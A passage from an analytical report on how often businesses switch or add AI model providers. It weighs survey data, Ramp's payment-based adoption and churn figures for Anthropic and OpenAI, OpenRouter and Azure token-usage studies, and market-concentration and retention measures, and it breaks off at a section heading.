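Counting upgrades as switches would more than close the gap. In Menlo's survey, 66% had upgraded and 11% had switched provider, so 77% had changed model within a year. At that rate, about 99% would have done so after three years. Dataiku's figure is only 55%, so most of its CIOs were probably not counting every upgrade. If a little over a third counted every upgrade and the rest counted only provider switches, Menlo's rates would give 55% over three years.

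The respondents' jobs may matter more. A technical decision-maker who answered Menlo's survey might run a single product, whereas a CIO is responsible for every AI application in a large company and can say yes if any one of them has changed model. If companies had just two applications, each with an independent 11% chance of switching in a year, 50% of them would have switched at least one within three years. CIOs of companies this size almost certainly oversee more than two. This is probably the biggest cause of the gap, because it could arise even if every respondent understood the question.

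Another problem with Zapier's 66% is that "AI vendor" and "AI platform" often mean a company that sells applications. In Madrona's survey, 48% of respondents named Microsoft as their main AI vendor. Including those who named Salesforce, Amazon or the search company Glean, 55% named a company known chiefly for software or cloud services, while 45% named OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. A company that replaced Microsoft Copilot with ChatGPT would have migrated between platforms, but might have used OpenAI's models both before and after. Converting Zapier's range of 28% to 66% to an annual rate, as with Dataiku's figure, gives between 10% and 30% a year. The low end matches Menlo's rate, but it excludes every migration that succeeded with difficulty.

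The number of applications a company has matters more for entrenchment than which annual rate is correct. A company with five applications, each with a 5% chance of changing provider in a year, has a 54% chance of switching at least one within three years. That is almost exactly Dataiku's figure, yet 86% of the applications would still be with their original provider. A CIO could therefore have experience of switching and still be responsible for a system that nobody has tried to move.

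## Ramp's payment records: added suppliers and monthly churn

Executives can forget a switch or count an upgrade as one, but payment records avoid both problems. Ramp provides US businesses with corporate cards and bill-payment software, and uses its customers' transactions to estimate what share of them pay each AI provider every month. In 2026, companies in these records added Anthropic to OpenAI much more often than they replaced one with the other. By October, at least 28.6% of the businesses in the sample were paying both.

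### What the index counts

Ramp (2026) counts a business as using a provider if it paid that provider anything in a given month, whether by card, invoice or bank transfer. Ramp's software finds the payments by reading merchant names and the line items on receipts and bills. Free tools and employees' personal accounts don't count at all. Because a business can pay several providers, the providers' shares add up to more than the share of businesses paying for any AI, as FRED Blog's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) points out. (The Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis runs the blog and now republishes the index.)

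Ramp's sample grew from over 30,000 businesses when Ramp (2025) introduced the index to more than 50,000 in spring 2026 and more than 85,000 by October. In describing its method, Ramp does not mention following a fixed group of firms. If it counts all its customers each month, a firm that was already using Claude when it joined Ramp would raise Anthropic's share even though the firm's own use of AI had not changed.

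Ramp's customers also lean towards the technology industry. In March 2026, 50.4% of them paid for AI, while a US government survey put the share of businesses using it at 18.9%. Ramp's *Business Spending Report Spring 2026* (2026) attributes the gap partly to the survey's method and partly to Ramp's customers being more "tech-forward" than the typical US business.

This affects the ranking of providers as well as the total. Ramp's *What drives AI adoption?* reports that in March, 66% of firms with venture capital funding paid Anthropic and 59% paid OpenAI. In the whole sample, OpenAI led by 35.2% to 30.6%. If venture-backed firms had grown by five points as a share of Ramp's customers, Anthropic's overall figure would have risen by at least 1.8 points without any firm changing provider.

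Ramp has no stake in which lab wins comparable to Menlo Ventures' holding in Anthropic. But it sells tools for tracking what companies spend on AI, so it benefits if customers think the market is volatile and needs watching. Its spring report calls AI the "most under-managed spend category".

### When Anthropic overtook OpenAI

In the figures Ramp first published, Anthropic's adoption among businesses rose from 19.5% in January to 34.4% in April, while OpenAI's fell from 35.9% to 32.3%. Ramp economist Ara Kharazian called this a "stunning reversal" in *Anthropic beats OpenAI on business adoption*. Three months later, Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis* put Anthropic at 43.5% and OpenAI at 39.7% for July, so OpenAI had apparently more than recovered its spring losses.

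Most of that recovery came from a change of method. On 9 June, Ramp's *How much does it cost to be AI-pilled?* (2026) announced updates "to better capture enterprise spend" on the two companies. It put Anthropic at 41% in May, up 2.5 points from April, and OpenAI at 39.5%, down 0.1. Those changes imply April figures of 38.5% for Anthropic and 39.6% for OpenAI under the new method, which are 4.1 and 7.3 points higher than under the old one.

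| 2026 | Anthropic, old method | OpenAI, old method | Anthropic, new method | OpenAI, new method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | 19.5% | 35.9% | 21.7% (calculated) | 41.1% (calculated) |
| April | 34.4% | 32.3% | 38.5% (calculated) | 39.6% (calculated) |
| May | – | – | 41.0% | 39.5% |
| July | – | – | 43.5% | 39.7% |
| October | – | – | 44.8% | 40.6% |

The January figures for the new method come from Ramp's *Business spend signals*, which reports that Anthropic gained 21.8 points between January and July and OpenAI lost 1.4. Those January figures may be for December, because Ramp's spring report labelled December's figures as January's.

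Under the new method, Anthropic took the lead in May rather than April, though Ramp still gives April as the date. OpenAI lost only about 1.5 points between January and April, compared with 3.6 under the old method, and by October it was within a point of where it had started the year. Anthropic's share more than doubled over the same period, so its growth did not depend on OpenAI having fewer customers.

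Smaller corrections are routine. Ramp's *Business AI adoption grew 2% in July* (2025) describes an earlier update to capture some API spending and new subscriptions that the index had missed. Ramp first put OpenAI at 39.8% for August 2026 and later revised this to 39.5%. A one-month change of a few tenths of a point therefore means very little.

OpenAI had objected to the index before the June revision. According to Axios' *Anthropic overtakes OpenAI in workplace AI adoption*, a spokesperson said that its large business deals "are not engagements where customers pay with a credit card". Ramp also counts invoices and bank transfers, so not paying by credit card wouldn't by itself exclude those deals. But Ramp's data omits multinationals that pay their suppliers through other software, and companies that buy OpenAI's models through Microsoft's cloud pay Microsoft rather than OpenAI. The revision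 partly supports OpenAI's complaint, since OpenAI gained far more than Anthropic when Ramp tried to better capture spending by large companies.

At the start of December, the latest data on Ramp's research page (Ramp, 2026) were still from October. That month, 6.3% of businesses paid SpaceXAI, up from 4.1% in September. Ramp had listed SpaceXAI as xAI until September.

### Replacement, addition or new buyers

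In February 2026, when Kharazian compared the three explanations for Anthropic's growth, the latest figures were for January. Anthropic had gained 2.8 points that month and OpenAI had lost 0.9.

About 4% of business customers were cancelling each month at both OpenAI and Anthropic. Kharazian concluded that customers were not replacing OpenAI with Anthropic, since that would have raised OpenAI's churn. The similar rates are good evidence against a mass departure, but they don't rule out a fair amount of switching, because OpenAI had more than twice as many customers and therefore more than twice as many cancellations.

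In December, 36.8% of businesses in the sample paid OpenAI and 16.7% paid Anthropic. If 4% of OpenAI's customers cancelled in January, OpenAI lost about 1.5% of all businesses in the sample. Anthropic lost about 0.7%, so to finish 2.8 percentage points higher, it must have gained about 3.5% of businesses. If every business that cancelled OpenAI had switched to Anthropic, they would have made up roughly two-fifths of Anthropic's new customers. The real proportion was presumably lower, because some of those businesses will have closed, given up on AI or already been paying Anthropic. Businesses replacing OpenAI could therefore have been a substantial part of Anthropic's growth, but not most of it.

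About 79% of Anthropic's customers also paid OpenAI. Ramp concludes that Anthropic's new users were existing OpenAI customers adding a second provider. But the figure covers all of Anthropic's customers at one time and doesn't show which provider they paid first. Some firms could have started with Claude and added ChatGPT, or bought both in the same month. Ramp's explanation probably holds for most of the overlap, since OpenAI had far more customers than Anthropic throughout 2025.

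Ramp also reports that 16% of all businesses paid both companies, compared with 8% a year earlier. The 8% is doubtful because in the same article, Anthropic's share a year earlier is 4%, and the businesses paying both cannot outnumber those paying Anthropic. One of the figures must be wrong or have a different base. If the 4% is right, the overlap at least quadrupled in a year, which would strengthen Ramp's case that businesses are adding suppliers.

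New buyers turned sharply towards Anthropic. In early December 2025, companies buying AI for the first time spent 60% of their money on OpenAI and 40% on Anthropic, according to the Ramp data in Axios' *The AI spending flip* (2026). By mid-March, Anthropic's share was over 73%. Ramp's *How did Anthropic do it?* reports that Anthropic won about 70% of first-time buyers in head-to-head comparisons with OpenAI.

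There were too few new AI buyers to explain most of Anthropic's growth. From January to April, under the old method, the share of businesses paying for any AI rose by 3.8 points, from 46.8% to 50.6%, while Anthropic's share rose by 14.9 points. Even if all the additional AI buyers had chosen Anthropic, they would account for only about a quarter of its gain. The number of first-time buyers was somewhat higher than the net increase, because some replaced firms that stopped paying for AI. The rest of the gain had to come from businesses that were already paying for AI, most of which were paying OpenAI.

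### What 4% a month means

At a constant churn of 4% a month, a provider would lose 39% of its customers within a year (0.96¹² ≈ 0.61). This looks high compared with the 11% of Menlo Ventures' respondents who had switched provider in a year.

The 39% assumes that every customer is equally likely to leave in every month, which is rarely true of subscriptions. If half of a provider's customers never leave and the other half leave at 8% a month, the overall rate starts at 4%, but only 32% of the original customers are gone after a year. The figure could be lower still if a small group of firms keeps starting and stopping. Ramp has not published how many of a given month's customers were still paying a year later, which would show the actual loss.

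Churn also includes firms that close, give up on AI or start buying the same model through another host, so not every cancellation is a switch. Some firms cancel without moving any work to another model. The insurer from the first section, for example, might have been paying both OpenAI and Anthropic, and using Claude only for an experiment that had ended.

A switch to Google would be especially hard to see in Ramp's data. Google includes its Gemini models in Workspace, its package of email and office software, so many businesses have no separate Gemini bill. Ramp puts Google at 4% to 5% of businesses and says this is probably an undercount. If the insurer dropped Claude and used the Gemini it was already paying for, Ramp would record a lost Anthropic customer and no new customer for any provider. Some switches between providers may therefore look like companies giving up on AI.

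Payment timing could also distort the figures. Ramp counts a business only in months when it pays, so a firm that paid for a whole year in January might seem to have left in February unless Ramp corrects for this. Ramp describes churn as cancelled subscriptions and contracts but does not explain how it identifies them.

The typical firm in the index also has much less to switch than the companies in the surveys. In October, Ramp found that the median firm paying for AI spent $16.32 per employee per month. For a firm with 20 employees, that is about $330 a month, probably spent mostly on chatbot subscriptions. Ramp counts firms with fewer than 25 employees as small and those with 100 or more as "large", while Menlo's enterprises had at least 5,000. A typical cancellation in the index is probably more like a small business dropping a few ChatGPT accounts than a bank replacing the model behind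 its fraud checks.

The 39% annual cancellation rate and the 11% annual rate of changing main provider can both be right. The two samples differ, but if they were alike, somewhat more than a quarter of cancellations would be changes of main provider.

### The claim that 43% of Anthropic's customers "switched"

Three months after Ramp ruled out replacement, its *The AI race has a new frontrunner but no clear winner* (2026) stated that 43% of Anthropic's customers "switched from another GenAI vendor", which seems to contradict the earlier conclusion. The article attributes the figure to a new Ramp report but does not define "switched".

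If "switched" means that these customers had left their old vendor, the claim conflicts with another figure in the same article: 52% of the businesses that used Anthropic or OpenAI used both. In April, on the old method, the two companies' shares added up to 66.7% of businesses. That total counts twice the businesses that paid both, so 43.9% of businesses paid at least one of the two (66.7% divided by 1.52) and 22.8% paid both. Therefore 66% of Anthropic's customers were still paying OpenAI, and at most 34% could have left it. To reach 43%, about one in eleven of Anthropic's customers would have to have left a smaller vendor instead, which is unlikely because Google, the next largest, had only 4.5% of businesses.

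The claim makes more sense if "switched" means that the customer had bought from another vendor first, whether or not it then left. The insurer that keeps GPT and adds Claude would then count as having "switched", and the 43% would be evidence that customers add suppliers, which fits the February finding reasonably well.

Ramp's vendor page for Anthropic, which draws on Ramp customers' purchasing and renewal records, lists a similar measure, also without defining it. This monthly "competitor switch rate" has stayed between 58% and 76% since May 2024 and was 67% in April 2026. It cannot be the share of rivals' customers who leave each month, because Ramp puts OpenAI's churn at 4%. It is more likely to be the share of Anthropic's customers, or of its new customers, who had used a competitor. The 43% figure also appears on that page, but as the share of Anthropic's customers that are mid-sized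 companies. The match may be a coincidence.

*The Great AI Switching*, an independent chart of Ramp data, defines its measure as the percentage of Anthropic's customers who used another AI provider first. It gives 34% for February 2026, whereas Ramp's vendor page gives a switch rate of 65% for that month without defining it. None of these figures can be used as a rate of provider switching until Ramp publishes a definition.

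### Businesses have not settled on one vendor

In the February article, Kharazian also considered the possibility that the overlap might be temporary. Companies might be trying Anthropic as a second vendor and would "eventually pick a winner", which would shrink the share paying both vendors.

In Ramp's October figures, at least 28.6% of businesses paid both Anthropic and OpenAI. That month, 44.8% paid Anthropic and 40.6% paid OpenAI, which adds up to 85.4%, but only 56.8% paid any AI company. The difference of 28.6 points must come from businesses that paid both and were counted twice. This is a minimum because some of the 56.8% paid only other AI companies. At least 64% of Anthropic's customers therefore also paid OpenAI, and at least 70% of OpenAI's customers also paid Anthropic.

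The change of method does not explain the increase from 16%. Under the new method, only about 21.7% of businesses paid Anthropic at the start of the year, so no more than that could have paid both. The share paying both has grown by at least seven points since then, and probably by more.

| Share of all businesses | January, old method | October, new method |
|---|---|---|
| Paying both | 16% | At least 28.6% |
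| Paying Anthropic but not OpenAI | About 4% | At most 16.2% |
| Paying OpenAI but not Anthropic | About 20% | At most 12.0% |

Up to October, the group of businesses paying only OpenAI shrank while the group paying both OpenAI and Anthropic grew, so businesses were not settling on a single supplier. Ramp's totals don't show how many businesses added Anthropic and how many dropped OpenAI, but the growth of the group paying both suggests that adding was common. Even among customers of platforms that offer hundreds of models, 96.4% still paid at least one of the two labs directly in June, according to Ramp's *Our latest data on China vs. the American AI Labs* (2026).

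One possible sign of consolidation is that the share of Anthropic's customers who also paid OpenAI seems to have fallen from 79% in January to about 66% in April, if the 52% figure is right. For October, the totals are consistent with any share from 64% to 91%. Anthropic was gaining customers who did not pay OpenAI. These could be former OpenAI customers or first-time buyers who chose only Claude, and Ramp could tell which by checking whether each had paid OpenAI before.

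The overlap shows that buying from OpenAI did not stop companies from also buying from Anthropic. It does not show that they could give up OpenAI, and few seem to have tried. Ramp goes further and takes the overlap as a sign that customers are free to move. Its May article calls many of them "free agents", and its June article has the heading "No vendor lock-in". Kharazian's own explanation for the overlap is that engineers prefer one model and the sales team another. If so, each team may depend on its supplier as much as if it were the company's only supplier.

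A second account removes some obstacles to leaving, because the company has already agreed terms with the other provider and its staff know how to use the product. If the insurer discovered a serious fault in Claude, it could start sending letters to GPT that afternoon, although it would still have to rewrite its prompts and check the summaries. Companies that try to drop a supplier will provide better evidence than the overlap does, because they will have to move that supplier's work elsewhere, and some may find that they can't.

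### A few hundred firms do most of the spending

The number of firms paying a supplier is a poor measure of how much work that supplier gets. The Decoder's *Anthropic overtakes OpenAI in B2B adoption for the first time* (2026) opens by saying that Anthropic now sells more AI to businesses than OpenAI, but later explains that Ramp's index does not track how much companies use or spend.

In Ramp's data, about 80% of the two labs' revenue comes from a small group of customers, largely venture-backed companies in technology, finance and technical services. In October, the median firm in the top 1% of spenders paid $10,200 per employee per month for AI, over 600 times what the median firm paid. That top 1% is 850 firms if it includes all of Ramp's 85,000 businesses, or about 480 if it includes only those paying for AI.

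If all of these firms cancelled OpenAI at once, its share in the index would fall by at most one point, less than it has moved in some ordinary months, but OpenAI would lose most of its revenue from Ramp's customers. If the other 99% of firms all left, the two labs would lose only about a fifth of their revenue. The 4% churn rate therefore describes the many small customers and could be far too high or too low for the few large ones. Ramp has not published churn by size of spending.

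Ramp publishes weekly figures for customers who use its software to manage token spending. These customers are not representative of all Ramp's customers, but the data cover use as well as payment. Between the week ending 25 September and the week ending 23 October, Anthropic's share of these customers' token spending rose from 51.3% to 60.5%, while OpenAI's fell from 44.2% to 35.1%. Over roughly the same weeks, the share of businesses paying each company changed by about one percentage point or less.

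Much of the nine-point shift that month came from a change in price. OpenAI's average price per million tokens fell by 42% in those four weeks, while Anthropic's fell by 16%. Measured in tokens, OpenAI's share fell only three points, from 40.2% to 37.2%. Total tokens grew by 37%, so OpenAI handled about 27% more in October than in September. If some customers moved work from OpenAI to Anthropic without cancelling, others more than replaced it.

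## OpenRouter and Azure usage data: fast turnover of models, concentrated use within firms

Usage data directly measure how much work each model does, in tokens. In the most thorough study of these data, a December 2025 paper, Demirer and colleagues found that the most-used models on OpenRouter changed completely within ten months, and that Anthropic, Google and xAI each led at some point in 2025. But where one model most clearly displaced another, both came from the same provider. On Microsoft Azure, most firms used one model for nearly all their work.

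### App developers on OpenRouter, larger firms on Azure

Demirer and colleagues collected the OpenRouter data from its public web pages and archived copies. The pages show how many tokens each model handled each day, with complete coverage from January 2025. They show individual customers' activity only for each model's 20 biggest users. Most customers are developers of apps and websites, many at start-ups, and programming accounted for nearly half of recent tokens. *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy* (Nagle and Yue, 2025) estimates that OpenRouter accounts for just under 1% of the total market for running language models.

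The second dataset comes from AI Foundry, which sells API access to models on Microsoft's Azure cloud. It records how many tokens each firm used on each model every day from July 2023 to June 2025. These firms are probably larger and more established than OpenRouter's customers. AI Foundry handled about 100 trillion tokens in the second quarter of 2025, roughly as many as OpenRouter handled in the whole year. The sample covers only some Azure customers and some models, and only OpenAI's models were widely used. Two of the four researchers work at Microsoft, and a third works at both Amazon and Boston University.

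Three of the four published a later version in the *Journal of Economic Perspectives* in summer 2026. *Summer 2026 Journal of Economic Perspectives Freely Available Online* (Taylor 2026) reproduces its abstract, which again reports frequent turnover among leading models and providers. The abstract names OpenRouter as the data source but does not mention Azure or firms that use several models, so the Azure results below come from the 2025 paper.

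The journal article also gives a reason to expect more turnover on OpenRouter than elsewhere. In a passage that asator quotes in *KI ist anders*, it distinguishes getting access to AI, which takes an API key and a few lines of code, from reorganising work around it. A hospital that adopts AI for diagnosis has to redesign its procedures, retrain staff and get regulatory clearance. The passage is about adopting AI for the first time, but a hospital that later changed models might have to repeat some of those steps, while someone who writes a phone app would have much less to repeat.

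### How quickly the leading versions change

The ten most-used models on OpenRouter in early December 2025 handled about 60% of its tokens, and none of them had existed in February of that year.

For the months in between, Demirer and colleagues give the ten models' share as 20% in their introduction and 30% in the body of the paper. Both figures can be right, because the 20% is for "four months ago", which means August in a paper dated 12 December, and the 30% is for September. xAI released Grok Code Fast 1 in late August, and within a week it accounted for a very large share of use. If it was one of the ten, as seems likely, it could account for the whole increase.

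The ranking kept changing in 2026. The table combines three snapshots of weekly use, from late February (ITC.ua, *Китайские ИИ-модели захватили 61% глобального рынка*, 2026), mid-June (NDTV Profit, *DeepSeek To MiniMax*) and October (Global Times, *Led by DeepSeek, Chinese AI models take top five positions*).

| Rank | Late February 2026 | Mid-June 2026 | 5–11 October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | MiniMax M2.5 | DeepSeek V4 Flash | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash |
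| 2 | Kimi K2.5 (Moonshot) | MiniMax M3 | GLM 5.3 Flash (Z.ai) |
| 3 | GLM-5 (Z.ai) | MiMo-V2.5 (Xiaomi) | MiMo-V2.6-Flash (Xiaomi) |
| 4 | Not reported | Hy3 (Tencent) | Step 5 Preview (StepFun) |
| 5 | DeepSeek V3.2 | Claude Opus 4.7 (Anthropic) | Hy4 preview (Tencent) |

No version appears twice, but three of the five providers in June's top five (DeepSeek, Xiaomi and Tencent) were still there in October with newer versions. Much of the turnover in versions could therefore be upgrades.

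In the week ending 1 November 2026, a new release of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash handled 48.1 trillion tokens, about a quarter of all use on OpenRouter. DoNews' *周Token消耗榜丨DeepSeek独占平台四分之一，三位匿名模型“转正”后走向分化* attributes much of this to developers moving over from the earlier release, which they could do without changing their code. The weekly totals fit that explanation. Use of the earlier release had fallen from 41 trillion tokens in the week of 5–11 October to 14.9 trillion, a drop equal to just over half of the new release's use.

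OpenRouter was growing so fast that the older models could have kept all the work they had in February 2025 and still dropped out of the top ten by December, so a new set of names at the top does not by itself show that anyone switched. According to ITC.ua, weekly use in late February 2026 was 12.1 trillion tokens, 12.7 times the level of a year before, which puts February 2025 at a little under 1 trillion a week. By September 2025, according to JDN's *Le tsunami des IA chinoises en graphiques* (2026), use had reached about 21 trillion a month, or roughly 5 trillion a week. Models outside December's top ten had 40% of the tokens. Even if total use had not grown since September, that would be 2 trillion a week, more than all models together handled in February.

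Developers did abandon some versions, but more quickly for some jobs than for others. The leading model for programming changed from Claude 3.5 to 3.7, then to 4 and 4.5, each time immediately after the new release. Users also adopted new models quickly for legal work. For trivia and marketing, where a Google model led, most users had still not moved to its latest version by December.

During 2025, usage on OpenRouter shifted towards more capable models while the average price per token hardly changed. On an index that combines several tests, the score of the model behind the median token rose from 0.30 to 0.44. The journal article, in a passage reproduced in asator's *LLMs werden radikal billiger*, presents this as evidence that firms upgrade as prices fall. That is probably true of many firms, but the median score would also have risen if existing customers had kept their old models and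 new customers had started on the latest ones.

Older versions have lasted longer in at least one other sample. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026) counts requests for open-weight models through a different hosted service. DeepSeek's V3 and R1, counted together, received more requests than the newer V3.2, and Qwen2.5-72B, a model from 2024, was still among the most popular. Developers who use OpenRouter may be unusually eager to try new models.

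### Leading providers change too

Anthropic's share of OpenRouter's tokens peaked at 50% in early 2025, after it released Claude 3.5 and 3.7. Google then overtook it with Gemini 2.0 and 2.5 and reached just over 40% by the middle of the year. In late August, xAI began to gain share from both with Grok Code Fast 1.

xAI did not stay ahead for long. JDN's figures put it first from September to November 2025, after which it fell out of the top five altogether. DeepSeek slipped to seventh in March 2026, then took first place in June. In the week ending 22 November, two of its models were first and second for the fifth week running, according to Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026).

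xAI's fall shows that a provider can lead on OpenRouter for three months without making itself hard to leave. It is a fairly easy case, though. xAI had subsidised Grok Code Fast 1, and developers could use it free of charge in the coding tool Roo Code, so many of them may have treated it as a bonus and never relied on it. Google's position has been much steadier. It was in the top five every month from September 2025 to August 2026, and led in four of them.

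OpenAI never led OpenRouter's rankings in that period. JDN suggests that OpenAI's customers mostly buy from it directly. That would fit Ramp's records, in which about 40% of businesses were paying OpenAI in October. OpenRouter's rankings are therefore a poor guide to whether companies are leaving OpenAI.

The leading provider also changes less often when usage is measured in dollars. EconoTimes' *Google Models Take First 2026 Spending Lead Over Anthropic on OpenRouter* (2026) reports that on 30 November 2026, customers spent more on Google's models than on Anthropic's for the first time that year. Anthropic had led Google in spending for eleven months, although Google ranked higher on average by tokens. The rankings differ because some models cost much more per token than others. In February, Claude Opus 4.6 cost about 17 times as much as MiniMax M2.5 per token sent and 23 times as much per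 token received. The cheap bulk jobs that account for a large share of tokens may well be the easiest to move to another model.

### Why concentration can stay high while leaders change

Economists often measure how concentrated a market is with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), which adds up the squares of the firms' market shares in per cent:

HHI = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

A monopoly scores 100² = 10,000. Four firms with 25% each score 4 × 25² = 2,500, and a market with many tiny firms scores close to zero.

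Demirer and colleagues calculated the index for twelve kinds of use on OpenRouter in 2025. Many, including programming, health and marketing, scored between 3,000 and 5,000, about what two or three equal-sized firms would score. Translation was the most concentrated, at nearly 8,000. If only two providers had shared the translation work, a score of 8,000 would mean one had about 89% of it.

The index for OpenRouter as a whole was much lower, because different providers lead in different kinds of work. Suppose that programming and translation each make up half of all use. If one provider has 80% of the programming and 20% of the translation, and a second provider has the rest, the index is 6,800 for each kind of work. It is only 5,000 overall, because each provider has half the market.

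A market can stay highly concentrated while its leader changes often, because the index depends only on the sizes of the shares, not on who holds them. Three providers with 50%, 30% and 20% score 3,800. If the first and third swap shares, the score stays the same, even though the former leader has lost more than half its share. Similarly, on OpenRouter in 2025, the largest provider at any given time had between 25% and 50% of tokens and the second-largest had between 15% and 30%, but the companies in those positions changed.

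Demirer and colleagues describe overall concentration as relatively stable, which slightly overstates the stability. The index squares each provider's share, so a leader with 50% adds 2,500 to it, compared with 625 for a leader with 25%. Their evidence supports the narrower claim that no provider steadily widened a lead over the others.

They also found that the index was about the same whether they calculated it for models or for providers. This suggests that each leading provider had one main model for each kind of work, because two popular models from the same provider would raise the provider index above the model index. For example, two models with 30% each add 1,800 to the model index. They also add 1,800 to the provider index if they belong to different providers, but 3,600 if they belong to the same one. Having one main model per provider also fits the pattern in programming, where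 developers soon gave up one Claude model for the next. The researchers draw the opposite conclusion, that when people use several models for one kind of work, those models often come from the same provider.

These results are mixed evidence on entrenchment. The leading model for a given kind of work can lose its place within months. But at any one time, most of the people doing that work may depend on one or two models, and a serious fault in the most popular one would affect a large share of them at once.

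### Where a new model's users come from

Demirer and colleagues studied six major releases on OpenRouter to find out whether new models take usage from old ones. For each, they compared daily use of the new model and of the five most popular existing models over the 20 days before and after the release.

The clearest result came after Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 24 February 2025. Use of Claude 3.5 Sonnet dropped at once, by nearly as much as use of the new model rose, while use of GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash hardly changed. Claude 4 Sonnet took over from Claude 3.7 in much the same way, although many people kept using the older model.

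Gemini 2.0 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok Code Fast 1 all grew without any such effect on other models. Claude 4 Sonnet kept growing steadily after Grok Code Fast 1 came out, even though both were mainly for coding. Anthropic and Google lost market share to xAI that autumn, but they apparently didn't lose work.

There are at least two explanations for the Sonnet pattern. *Demand for LLMs* (Fradkin, 2025), a preliminary version of this research, suggests that people who wanted the best coding model were already using Sonnet 3.5 and found it easy to move to Sonnet 3.7. Alternatively, some users may be loyal to the brand. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro cost less than Claude 3.7 Sonnet ($1.25 versus $3 per million input tokens) and scored higher on a coding test (72.9% versus 60.4% for Sonnet without extended reasoning), yet Claude was still handling more tokens in April 2025.

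Fradkin offers several possible reasons why demand can persist when switching seems so easy. Claude may have been better in ways the tests didn't measure, people may have trusted the brand, or coding tools may have worked better with it. Only the last would clearly make it hard to switch. Gemini 2.5 Pro had also been available for just a few weeks, at first in a free version with strict usage limits, so many developers had barely had a chance to switch.

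The evidence that users upgrade models is much stronger than the evidence that they don't switch providers. Fradkin found that daily use of OpenRouter grew from about 50 billion tokens to over 250 billion between January and April 2025. At that pace, total use rises by 43% in 20 days, so a rival model that would otherwise have grown with the market could lose 30% of its expected use to a new release and still look flat on a chart. Use of Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek V3 did flatten when Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro. There was no sudden break, but gradual provider switching would produce the same pattern.

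The 20-day window also makes upgrades easier to detect than switches between providers. A developer can upgrade to a new Sonnet on the day of release, but might need a month or more to adapt prompts to another provider's model, and that switch would then fall outside the window.

Lisk (2026), in *Substitution Across LLM API Products in the OpenRouter Market*, estimated how customers respond to prices. The data cover 53 models from 11 providers over 27 weeks, from August 2025 to February 2026. Because the prices of individual models hardly ever changed, Lisk combined each provider's models into up to three products: flagship, balanced and value. The average price of a product can change even when no model's price does, for example when customers move to a cheaper model within it.

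Lisk then estimated cross-elasticities, which measure how much the use of one product rises when another gets more expensive. If a product's price went up by 10%, use of another product in the same group (open-weight or closed) would rise by about 1.3% on average, while use of a product in the other group would rise by less than 0.1%. Substitution within each group was about 15 times as strong as substitution between them, with a plausible range of 10 to 49 times.

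This doesn't establish whether Sonnet's customers are unusually loyal. Combining models hides most upgrades, because a customer who moves between two versions in the same product isn't counted as moving. Lisk's method also assumes that customers who leave one closed product spread across the other closed products according to their popularity. It treats a move from Claude Opus to Claude Sonnet the same as a move to Gemini, so it cannot detect a preference for staying with Anthropic. Lisk does add a second division to Demirer and colleagues' findings, between open-weight and closed models.

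The later rise of Chinese models on OpenRouter doesn't necessarily contradict that dividing line. These models, most of them open-weight, overtook American ones in March 2026, shortly after Lisk's data end, and JDN puts their share at nearly two-thirds by July. But OpenRouter handled over 380 trillion tokens in August, and a third of that is about 127 trillion, six times what all models had handled in September 2025. American providers could have lost their majority without losing any of their earlier work. Lisk's finding would still hold if most of the new work had gone straight to cheap open-weight models.

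### Most Azure firms rely on one model

The Azure records break down usage by firm, so they show how each firm divides its work among models. In mid-2023, about 25% of the firms used more than one model in a given month. By mid-2025, nearly 50% did.

In June 2025, most of the firms with several models used one of them for over 90% of their tokens, although a substantial minority used a second model for at least 15%. More than three-quarters of all firms, including those with only one model, relied on a single model for over 90% of their use. Demirer and colleagues conclude that firms with several models are mostly experimenting.

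Some of them may have been upgrading instead. A firm that moved from GPT-4 to GPT-4o on the 28th of the month would have used two models that month, one of them for over 90% of its tokens. Firms on Azure could upgrade quickly. When OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024, the share of firms using each of the two most popular existing models fell immediately and steeply. Other firms may use a second model for important work that needs few tokens. The insurer might use one model to summarise every claim letter and another to check only the disputed claims.

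These figures track models and provide very little information about providers. Azure did not offer Claude during the study period. It offered models from xAI, Meta and DeepSeek, but firms mostly used OpenAI's. As in Menlo's count, a firm using several OpenAI models would count as using multiple models. If the insurer used GPT-4o on Azure and Claude on Amazon's cloud, it would count as using only one. The increase from 25% to 50% is therefore not evidence that firms were becoming less dependent on OpenAI. The 90% figure also doesn't show that they were tied to OpenAI, because the data would not include any suppliers they used outside Azure.

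A second OpenAI model would help the insurer if one version had a fault, but not if OpenAI raised all its prices or if every GPT model had the same flaw.

Fradkin found that people used models from several providers within individual apps. In April 2025, users of the coding tools Cline and Roo Code chose Claude 3.7 Sonnet most often and Gemini 2.5 Pro second, and many used DeepSeek's models. But these are totals across each app's users, and they would be the same whether each developer moved between Claude and Gemini every day or half used only Claude and the other half only Gemini. OpenRouter's public figures do not track individual accounts, so we cannot tell from them which is closer to the truth.

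## OpenRouter retention data: who stays with a model and who responds to price

OpenRouter's internal records follow each account over time, so unlike its public rankings of model usage, they show whether the same customers keep using a model. *State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025) used these records to study more than 100 trillion tokens. Most people who tried a model soon stopped using it, but in two groups of early users, about 40% were still using theirs after five months. The researchers think those users were locked in. The same pattern would also appear if many people had upgraded, or if early users were more committed than later ones.

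OpenRouter and Andreessen Horowitz conducted the study together. Andreessen Horowitz's investments in AI companies are worth more if those companies keep their customers. OpenRouter charges a 5.5% fee when customers buy credit, so it earns more when developers use it more.

### How cohort retention works

A cohort is a group of accounts that first used a model in the same month. To measure retention for Claude 4 Sonnet, the researchers take every account that first used it in May 2025 and count how many used it in each later month. They repeat this for every starting month after that, which gives one retention curve per cohort.

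Retention in month k = members of the group active in month k ÷ all members of the group

If 1,000 accounts started in May and 400 of them used the model in October, retention at month five is 40%.

Users who lapse and return count as retained, so a developer who used Claude 4 Sonnet in May, stopped over the summer and came back in October would count at month five. The study mentions no minimum amount of use, so a developer who had moved nearly everything to Gemini but still sent Claude an occasional request would presumably count too. The 40% is therefore not the share of users who relied on the model continuously for five months.

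### Most groups shrank quickly

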